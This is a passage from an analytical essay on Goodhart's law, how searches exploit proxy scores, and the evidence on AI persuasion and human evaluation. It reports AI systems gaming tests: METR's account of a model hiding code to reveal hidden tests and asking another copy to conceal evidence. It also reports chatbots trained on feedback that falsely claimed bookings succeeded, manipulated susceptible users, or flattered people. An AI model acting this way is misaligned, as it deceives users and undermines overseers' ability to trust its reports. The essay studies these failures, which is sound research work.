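| 40 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

The first two designs leave some of the budget unspent, so an architect can improve both welfare and display, and the score rises along with the value. A panel that had seen only designs like these would reasonably conclude that its scoring worked. The third design spends the whole budget. From there, moving a unit from welfare to display removes one point from the score and adds two. The highest possible score therefore goes to a design that gives readers nothing, which is worse than all the others and worse than a random division of the budget.

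The example is set up to end badly, because display always earns two points per unit, however much there already is. If each extra unit impressed the panel less, the best-scoring design would be a compromise. For instance, if the score were welfare plus ten times the square root of display, the best-scoring design would spend 25 units on display and 75 on welfare. This would waste a quarter of the budget, but the town would still get a decent library.

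Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when a trade-off of this kind must end badly. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose score includes only some of them. In their example, a website recommends posts to its users. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but scores the machine only on the first two because they are easier to measure. The model makes these assumptions:

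- The person is better off whenever any attribute increases, and the score rises whenever any attribute that it includes increases. Both change smoothly, without jumps.
- Resources are limited, so that beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The machine keeps improving the score until it reaches the highest feasible score, or gets as close as anyone likes.

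Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use what that freed to raise an attribute that is in the score.

This need not be terrible, since the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions that guarantee a bad result. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set.) Second, at least one of the missing attributes must be able to fall far enough, and how far depends on the level of utility chosen. Whatever that level is, the machine then eventually leaves the person at or below it. This happens whatever method the machine uses and whichever attributes the score leaves out.

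The first condition will often hold. Given some technical assumptions, it holds if each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute does less good as that attribute grows. In the website example, whichever two attributes the score includes, the owner is better off at first, but the gains then level off and turn into losses.

The theorem does not strictly cover the library, because the panel's score includes welfare but gives it too little weight. If the panel scored display alone, the theorem's conclusion about missing attributes would apply, and welfare would again end at zero. Welfare could not fall below that, since a library can't spend less than nothing on its readers, but things like safety or freedom can fall much further.

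*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is closer to the case where a score leaves nothing out but gives something the wrong weight. An agent can reach its real goal for a large reward, but must then spend a very long time in a state that earns little. It can instead stay at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. If the score gives the stepping stone even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent earns more by staying there and collecting that small amount repeatedly. Similarly, a committee that earned a little credit for every pound it raised could keep raising money for ever and never build the library.

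### Four forms of Goodhart's law

These are all examples of Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four forms in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, summarises them.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because the score is imperfectly related to the value, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones. The optimiser's curse is an example. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because scepticism about the scores deals with it. Thomas and Kwa also put their heavy-tailed case in this category. Scepticism would help in that case too if the evaluator knew how large its rare mistakes could be, because it would then pass over the most extreme scores and choose a lower-scoring candidate.

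In the **extremal** form, the search moves outside the range in which the score and the value went together. The library budget is an example, because the relationship reverses once all the money is spent. This form is harder to anticipate because there is no sign of it within the ordinary range.

A **causal** failure occurs when the score rewards something that accompanies value without producing it. Gao and colleagues give the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because informative answers are often long. A search that favours length will get longer answers that are no more informative.

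In the **adversarial** form, another agent manipulates the score for its own purposes. Armstrong's evil AI, which designs a siren world, is the obvious example. One reader of his post classified it this way, and classified siren and marketing worlds that nobody designed as regressional, extremal, or both.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because with ordinary noise the measure remains good in the sense that more selection still brings more value. Anyone who cites Goodhart's law against a powerful search should therefore say which form they mean, since the regressional form alone gives little reason for fear.

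### Do good things come together?

One commenter who doubted that marketing worlds would be bad used abortion as an example. He expected that asking only for a low abortion rate would also bring less disease, poverty and sexism, since they all tend to go together.

Armstrong replied that resources are finite. Some worlds have a lot of both A and B, but the world with the most A may have little B. The world with the fewest abortions would be one where nobody conceives, or where there are no people. The commenter answered that he could specify a free society with abortion and birth control available to everyone. Armstrong said that the AI behind a marketing world would remove real liberty whenever doing so made the world look freer. He expected such worlds to normally involve hidden control like that in his puppet example.

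The commenter's best example was a car. If you ask for one that is fast, efficient and durable, but forget to ask for it to be aerodynamic, you still won't get a car shaped like a brick, because it would take more work to make a brick go as fast. He thought it would likewise take extra work to build a society that was free, educated and fair but full of crime. Armstrong did not really answer this. The discussion moved on to whether anyone could define liberty for a machine, and Armstrong argued that it would be easier to build a powerful AI than to make one respect liberty.

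The example is good, but it depends on how the customer tests the car. If she times it round a track, air resistance slows a brick-shaped car, so the designer has to deal with it. If she judges the car from photographs because she has noticed that fast cars are usually sleek, the designer can send her a sleek shell with no engine. Human goods may well be as closely connected as speed and shape. That connection protects people when the score depends on the goods themselves, or on effects that nobody can produce without them. It protects them much less when the score depends on signs that a designer can produce without the goods, and most of what an inspector would see of a future is signs.

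The commenter is still right that a convincing fake takes work. In the library example, if each unit of display earned half a point instead of two, the best-scoring design would spend everything on readers. The outcome depends on whether real improvement or display raises the score more for the same effort. For a poor design, real improvement is often easier, because there are obvious faults to fix. It presumably gets harder as the faults run out, while a trick that works on the panel may take about as much effort as before. If so, a strong search is more likely than a weak one to reach the point where fooling the panel is the easiest way left to raise the score.

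## How strongly can an optimised message or image affect the person who examines it?

If splendid drawings could add only a few points to a design's score, the panel would sometimes choose a slightly worse library, but nobody would call the drawings unsafe. Armstrong's siren world would need a much stronger effect, enough to win over a viewer who found it frightening at first. The billboard in the paperclip story would need a stronger effect still, enough to lead its reader to build the machine. Nobody has tested either, but researchers have optimised arguments, rewards and pictures to influence ordinary people and measured how well they worked.

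### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The largest of these studies is also the closest to a search. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted by text for an average of nine minutes with a language model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. In the average condition, they moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation.

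In some of the conversations, the researchers used best-of-n. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener saw only the one that a second model predicted would change their mind the most. The second model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. With openly available chatbots, best-of-n moved opinion by a further 2.3 points. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

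The score used to select replies did not include accuracy, so it neither rewarded nor penalised false claims directly. But it favoured replies with more checkable claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. The false claims don't seem to have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

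Choosing the best of 12 drafts is a weak search. If the persuasiveness of possible replies followed a bell curve, choosing from a million drafts instead would roughly triple the gain, to about 7 points. That would be a lot for a short political chat, but far from irresistible. The gain could be smaller if the drafts are too alike, which may be why selection added only 0.6 points on average with chatbots that their developers had already trained heavily. It could also be larger, because the estimate leaves out replies that the chatbot would almost never write, and a stronger search might well include them.

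The experiments also compared different instructions to the model. Telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, beating a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.3 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting the issue in moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. These results gave little sign that each person has a hidden weakness that a tailored message can exploit. People mostly changed their views because the model gave them what looked like reasons, which is also how a person learns from a good plan.

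Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. They also found that chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A written plan is therefore probably less dangerous than a system that can explain the plan and answer the examiner's doubts.

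### AI against champion debaters

A comparison with skilled humans makes the size of these effects easier to judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared attempts by AI systems and several groups of people to change participants' minds about ten UK policies. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The figures again show the difference, in points on a 100-point scale, from a chat about something unrelated.

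| Human persuaders | Number | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for two days of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any moment in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

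The AI's advantage seems to have been that it could write more, and faster. It produced replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This makes it unlikely that the AI had found wording that people cannot resist.

This is less comforting if the examiner's job is to catch mistakes, because participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The listeners had only 15 minutes and little reason to check, and an examiner with a library and a week would surely do better. But a search that produces text much faster than anyone can check it would reduce that advantage.

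People give up little by changing their opinions about policy, so a further experiment tested whether they would give away money. It compared an AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give away as much of it as they liked. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants could give at most £1, and the result may not carry over to larger sums.

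### Time, company and warning

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the opinions of 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

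An examiner who could wait before deciding would therefore be safer, though a month might not be long enough, and few committees would wait ten months. Waiting would not help with a decision already made, and it might not help an examiner who kept going back to the same source. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effects last or grow.

None of these experiments had people discuss the matter with anyone else before their second rating. A colleague who hadn't seen the message would probably talk some of them out of their new view, but a persuaded examiner might also persuade her colleague. The 2026 participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. But a label is much milder than a warning that the writer may be trying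 to deceive you, and a sensible examiner would have that warning in mind from the start.

The researchers also note that people outside a paid study rarely sit through long, fact-filled conversations with an AI about politics. This limits how much a campaign could influence the public, but it doesn't protect an examiner, who is paid to read the material closely.

A bad candidate can win without overwhelming the examiner. The AI systems in the first two experiments of 2026 moved opinion by about 14 points on average. If an advocate as good as those systems could raise a score by the same amount, a library that deserved 70 would beat one that deserved 80 but had no advocate. The danger shrinks if every design has an equally good advocate, since all the scores then rise together. It is greatest when the search rewards persuasiveness itself, because the search then tends to return the candidate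 with the best advocate.

### Steering choices without arguing

In the persuasion experiments, people could read the argument and disagree with it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to influence people without an argument. They used neural networks to model how people choose in a particular task, and built an adversary to exploit weaknesses in those choices and steer each person's behaviour towards a pattern the researchers had picked.

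One experiment was a "bandit" task, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The player chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the rewards which one seems better. Here, a computer behind the scenes supplied the rewards. Another task tested whether people could hold back a response when they should, and a third involved a social decision. The adversary succeeded in all three.

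These were simple laboratory tasks, and success meant shifting a pattern of choices, which is much less than making someone follow orders. The bandit player was also unusually vulnerable, because the adversary controlled the rewards she was trying to learn from. Someone exploring a simulated future is closer to the player's position than someone reading a plan, who can check it against other things she knows, because the simulation supplies whatever the explorer finds when she looks further. Armstrong's siren world works this way, with each doubt leading the viewer to a discovery that settles it.

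### Pictures that change what people see

The most dramatic results come from vision. Researchers have known for years that slightly changing a photograph's pixels can make an image-recognition program misclassify an elephant as a clock. People still see an elephant with faint noise in the same picture, so it was natural to think they were immune.

Image changes designed to mislead machine vision can also slightly influence people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with nearly 400 people each. Participants saw two slightly altered versions of one photograph and chose, with no time limit, which looked more like, for example, a cat. They picked the version that machine vision models also rated as more cat-like only about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

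A smaller experiment with 38 people used stronger alterations and showed the pictures very briefly. Participants misclassified the altered pictures 4 to 9 percentage points more often than pictures with the same alteration turned upside down. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%, respectively. People still usually identified the animal correctly when they had time to look, and some of their mistakes may have occurred because the alterations hid useful parts of the picture.

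Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by using a better model of human vision. They searched for image alterations that would fool neural networks trained to withstand small ones. Then 119 people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose which of nine animals they showed. When the alterations were designed to hide the original animal, about 90% of answers named a different one. When they were designed to make people see a particular animal, 60% of answers named it, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The alterations were less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two photographs.

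Random alterations of the same size don't change people's answers, and alterations designed to fool an ordinary network barely change them. Finding the effective ones took a search guided by a fairly accurate model of human vision. This is a reason to distrust the bell-curve estimate for persuasive replies, which assumed that a search only picks the best of a random sample. A guided search can find things that random sampling would almost never produce. The nearest equivalent for arguments is probably the model that predicted changes of opinion, and choosing replies by its predictions increased the change in opinion by a couple of points. Nobody knows whether the gain was this small because the model was crude or because opinions are harder to shift than judgements about briefly glimpsed animals.

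Gaziv's subjects may not have made a mistake. If a search redraws parts of a dog to look like parts of a frog, "frog" may be a fair description of the result. Participants also had to name one of the nine animals even if all they saw was an odd blur. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, raised a similar problem with an earlier experiment, in which people had seemed to agree with the machines' mistaken labels. One of the pictures was a fluorescent orange curve that a network labelled a volcano. "Volcano" looks like a much better guess when the other options don't resemble an orange curve, so Dujmović and his colleagues replaced them with a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. They argue that the agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on how the experimenter sets up the choice.

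None of these pictures affected people beyond changing what they saw. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference to Gaziv's results, but that is still only a glimpse, and examiners can look again or ask someone else. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a way to produce images that different people see differently. A second opinion on such an image would at least reveal that something was odd, but it would not expose an image that fooled everyone in the same way.

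### Flashing images

Flashing images can injure people with photosensitive epilepsy even if they don't believe or understand what they are looking at, as in Bostrom's example of a Japanese cartoon. A warning helps them only if they then look away, and discussing the images afterwards doesn't help.

The harmful property is at least simple enough for a computer to measure before anyone watches. Under web accessibility standards, for instance, designers should avoid content that flashes more than three times in a second. There would be no such rule for a hazard that nobody had discovered yet.

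A search that rewarded the examiner's approval would also not favour flashing patterns that cause seizures, because an examiner does not approve of anything while having a seizure. The coloured flashes that Armstrong mentions would have to make the viewer like this particular future while leaving her otherwise functioning normally. Nothing in the evidence on epilepsy suggests that flashes can do that.

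### Why people should be hard to manipulate

Evolution gives us a general reason to expect modest effects on judgement. Beth Barnes (2021) argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that it has probably already removed the easy ways of manipulating people. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation. A person who would do something drastic after a short talk with someone she had no reason to trust would not have survived long. A stranger or a machine is therefore unlikely to find many easy tricks.

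The historical evidence mostly supports Barnes's view. MKUltra, the American intelligence programme that tried to develop mind control, had little success, though her impression is that it was not especially well run. People have long been able to fake photographs without causing very much harm. Political canvassing generally has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

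The argument has two weak points. Evolution can protect people only against things their ancestors encountered, which did not include strobe lights or photographs with carefully altered pixels. The argument also covers only people one has no reason to trust. Examiners may trust the output of a search more than they would trust a stranger, because they or their colleagues built the search to find something good.

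Barnes still worries, mainly about time and trust. Friends and partners probably change people's views much more than advertisements do. Persuaders have always lacked the time to spend hours with each person, but an AI companion or assistant has that time. It also doesn't have to convince anyone permanently in one conversation, as long as it becomes the source that a person trusts most and she comes back before the effect wears off. If Barnes is right, the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after single conversations is less reassuring than it looks.

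She also notes that some people with brain damage become certain of things that are plainly false, such as that impostors have replaced their families. So a human brain can hold a belief against overwhelming evidence. She says that producing a chosen false belief in a healthy person is much harder, but she suspects that a person's judgement of whom to trust might be unusually easy to interfere with, and that this may be part of how cults work.

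Training an AI to persuade people would also be cheap. She estimates that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations in which paid volunteers told an AI whether it had changed their minds. Even without such a programme, companies that train AI on customers' approval may teach it to tell people what they want to hear. She hopes people will adopt trustworthy AI systems to filter out manipulative material before AI persuasion becomes too effective.

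She proposes a test of "highly competent persuasion" that is much closer to an examiner's situation than any of the experiments. The tester tells a participant that they will talk to an AI that can produce realistic fake pictures and videos, and that may be lying or trying to manipulate them. The participant can talk to it for as long as they want. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the participant comes away trusting it more than their other sources of information, and continues to for the next few days.

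An AI that shifts an unwarned person's view on housing or tax by 14 points is still far from passing the test. Barnes gave a 15% chance that a determined effort could build an AI that passes, at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, but she called her numbers "very made-up".

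## Do AI systems optimised for approval already produce convincing wrong answers?

Armstrong's marketing worlds can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Companies already reward language models for winning approval, on a much smaller scale, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the models on people's ratings, usually by way of a reward model. If Armstrong is right, RLHF should sometimes make wrong answers more convincing, even though everyone involved wants right ones.

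A small-scale marketing world would be a wrong answer that training for approval has made more convincing and that someone accepts after trying to judge it. Many of the mistakes language models make have nothing to do with such training, and some are hard to spot simply because the question is hard.

### What counts as manipulation

The word "manipulation" suggests a schemer, which a marketing world does not need. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe the possible meanings of the word along four axes:

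- **Incentive:** training rewards the system for changing what people do, believe, prefer or feel.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how the influence will serve an objective. This implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one definition, the person would have been better off without the influence.

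Incentives, intent, hidden influence and harm are all hard to measure. A system may never discover a behaviour that its training would reward, so an incentive alone is weak evidence of the behaviour. Intent depends on what the system expects its actions to do, and a language model's expectations can't be observed directly. Asking people whether they noticed a hidden influence may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires knowing how the person would have changed anyway, since people also change for good reasons, such as reading the news.

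For marketing worlds, the useful definition of manipulation is influence, intended or not, that training rewards, that people don't recognise for what it is, and that leaves them worse off.

### Wrong answers that people stopped catching

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money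 for correct judgements.

The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the public's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

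| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were right only slightly more often than before. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so carelessness doesn't explain this.

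The trained model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. Its arguments were also consistent, whereas the untrained model's sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed all the students' tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clear layout made the fault easy to find.

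These look like genuine cases of convincing wrong answers, but there is a serious objection to the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages short before the model received them. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models never received the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

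They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. For the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut short roughly a third of the problems and allowed only short programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable ones. They did not repeat that task or the tests with human evaluators.

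The objection greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training misleads people this much. But the evaluators in the original experiment still accepted more wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. That experiment resembles a version of the library example in which the architects could improve the drawings but hardly the building. When Chandna and colleagues made it possible to score well by being right, training mostly taught the model to answer correctly. People who ask an AI for a plan for the distant future may be closer to the original experiment, because nobody has all the information needed to check such a plan.

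### Picking out the people who can be misled

The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had also helped lead an experiment in which that incentive had large effects. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how they took a small chatbot that already had safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

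In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower if it mentioned the error. After training, it often falsely said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

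The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in what they told it, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed. An examiner who tried the chatbot, or read a random sample of its conversations, would probably have seen nothing wrong.

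Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead of making false claims. The second model was less likely to catch this, much as we would expect from Armstrong's argument about filters.

The users were all simulated. The researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour, and gave the susceptible 2% backgrounds that made them gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows that training can find such a weakness if it exists, but not how many people have it. The researchers also note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. An examiner would be more exposed if the system had information about their habits and opinions.

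### Saying misleading things that are true

A convincing wrong answer need not contain a false statement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is using true statements to give a false impression, much as an architect might draw a library only from its one good side. After training, more than 80% of answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, and all four kinds became more common in a test about buying products. But counting misleading phrases does not show how often they led anyone to a bad decision.

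Part of the problem may be that people rate advice before they find out whether it was any good. *RLHS* (2025) trained a model on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing a simulation of what would follow from its answer. In a study with human participants, this model served people better than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and they also rated it more highly in hindsight. This is encouraging for advice about shopping, where a simulation can be fairly simple and accurate. The method would help less with choosing a future, because the examiner finds the simulated consequences themselves hard to judge.

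### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The technical term is "sycophancy", which covers both flattering users and agreeing with whatever they believe.

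The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked good individually, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody was specifically testing for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback over the expert testers' unease.

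The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is the closest real case to a marketing world. OpenAI selected a flattering model, which nobody wanted, partly because people approved of it, and counted that approval in the model's favour in its checks before release. The effect was weak, though. Expert testers partly noticed the flattery before the launch, and OpenAI recognised the fault within a few days of general release. OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake and didn't state in it how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

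Later research gives a reason to doubt that approval is the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of their training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on people's preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. The biggest increase in any later stage, from 82% to 94% on one measure, came when one model trained on tasks with checkable results.

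Much of a chatbot's flattery may therefore be imitation of example answers, which would make it an ordinary flaw and not something a search found by probing its judges. The distinction is not quite clean, because those examples may come from other chatbots that were trained on approval. The measurements are also disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that a common test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, fails to separate the influence of the user's claim from how strongly the model favoured its first answer.

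Users are unlikely to correct sycophancy through their ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, even though it could change their behaviour for the worse. Another study, summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 11 models on moral conflicts and found that they took the user's side in 48% of cases, whichever side that was. Two people who had quarrelled could therefore each believe that an impartial adviser had agreed with them.

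### Answers that fool only the automatic evaluator

Developers increasingly use language models to mark other models' answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that some of these judges marked replies as correct even when they contained no real answer. How often this happened varied widely between judges, and the researchers trained one that made the mistake much less often.

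A strong search would probably find a fault like this, since an empty reply is far easier to produce than a correct one. The reply would be a wrong answer with a high score, but it would mislead only someone who looked at the score without reading it. If the town used such a judge to rank library designs, the winner might be a blank sheet of paper, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous.

A more recent case is harder to classify. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden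 methods. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tests' reliable range |

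The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. An answer that the model copied from hidden code might well be correct, but it would be a mistake to take the score as evidence of ability. METR's staff did not make that mistake in the cases they detected, although the automatic scoring had missed the cheating.

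They can't say the same about cheating that they failed to detect. METR saw signs that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told it of attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that such tendencies were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. If later models showed far fewer, it might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. That is an awkward position for an examiner, who would normally take fewer visible faults as good news. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

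### Two papers that convinced nobody

AI systems do not always use a misleading argument when it could win them approval. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to AI agents, here meaning language models that can run programs, search the web and work for days without help. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and access to computers for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, and the researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the result.

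The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but the reviewers easily saw that their experiments were badly chosen and their conclusions did not follow. One agent, for example, tried a few methods, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could work.

The agents also had a reason to mislead, because they were told to aim for a good review and could try out drafts on AI reviewers first. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more appealing. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. When a reviewer objected, they usually added caveats, which made the papers more honest but almost unreadable. Helper programs invented or misstated results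 five times, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers repeated one with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had cheated so often in METR's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. So the same model may exploit its evaluator in one setting and not in another, possibly because METR's tasks had hidden tests for it to find, whereas a research paper has no answer key.

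The result is reassuring about these agents, but we can't infer much from it about a strong search. The agents revised their drafts for only about fifteen rounds, and the original authors were about the hardest readers to fool, because they had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. The AI reviewers were more lenient. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "Weak Reject", and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts.

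Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could bring quick progress if developers trained agents against it. They could not tell whether their own reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. If developers trained agents against an unreliable reviewer, they would be repeating Wen's experiment, this time with scientific papers, and readers would rarely have spent months on the question beforehand.

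## Can a search do harm before anyone sees its results?

A search could do harm even through candidates it discards before anyone sees them, if scoring them involves modelling somebody who can suffer or who is clever enough to interfere with the search. Searches through possible futures are especially likely to have this problem, because most of what makes a future good or bad happens to the people in it.

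### People inside the model

Bostrom, who suggested the term "mindcrime", illustrated it in *Superintelligence* with an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations of people to study human psychology. It exposes them to stimuli, records how they react, and destroys them when it has nothing more to learn, much as scientists do with laboratory rats.

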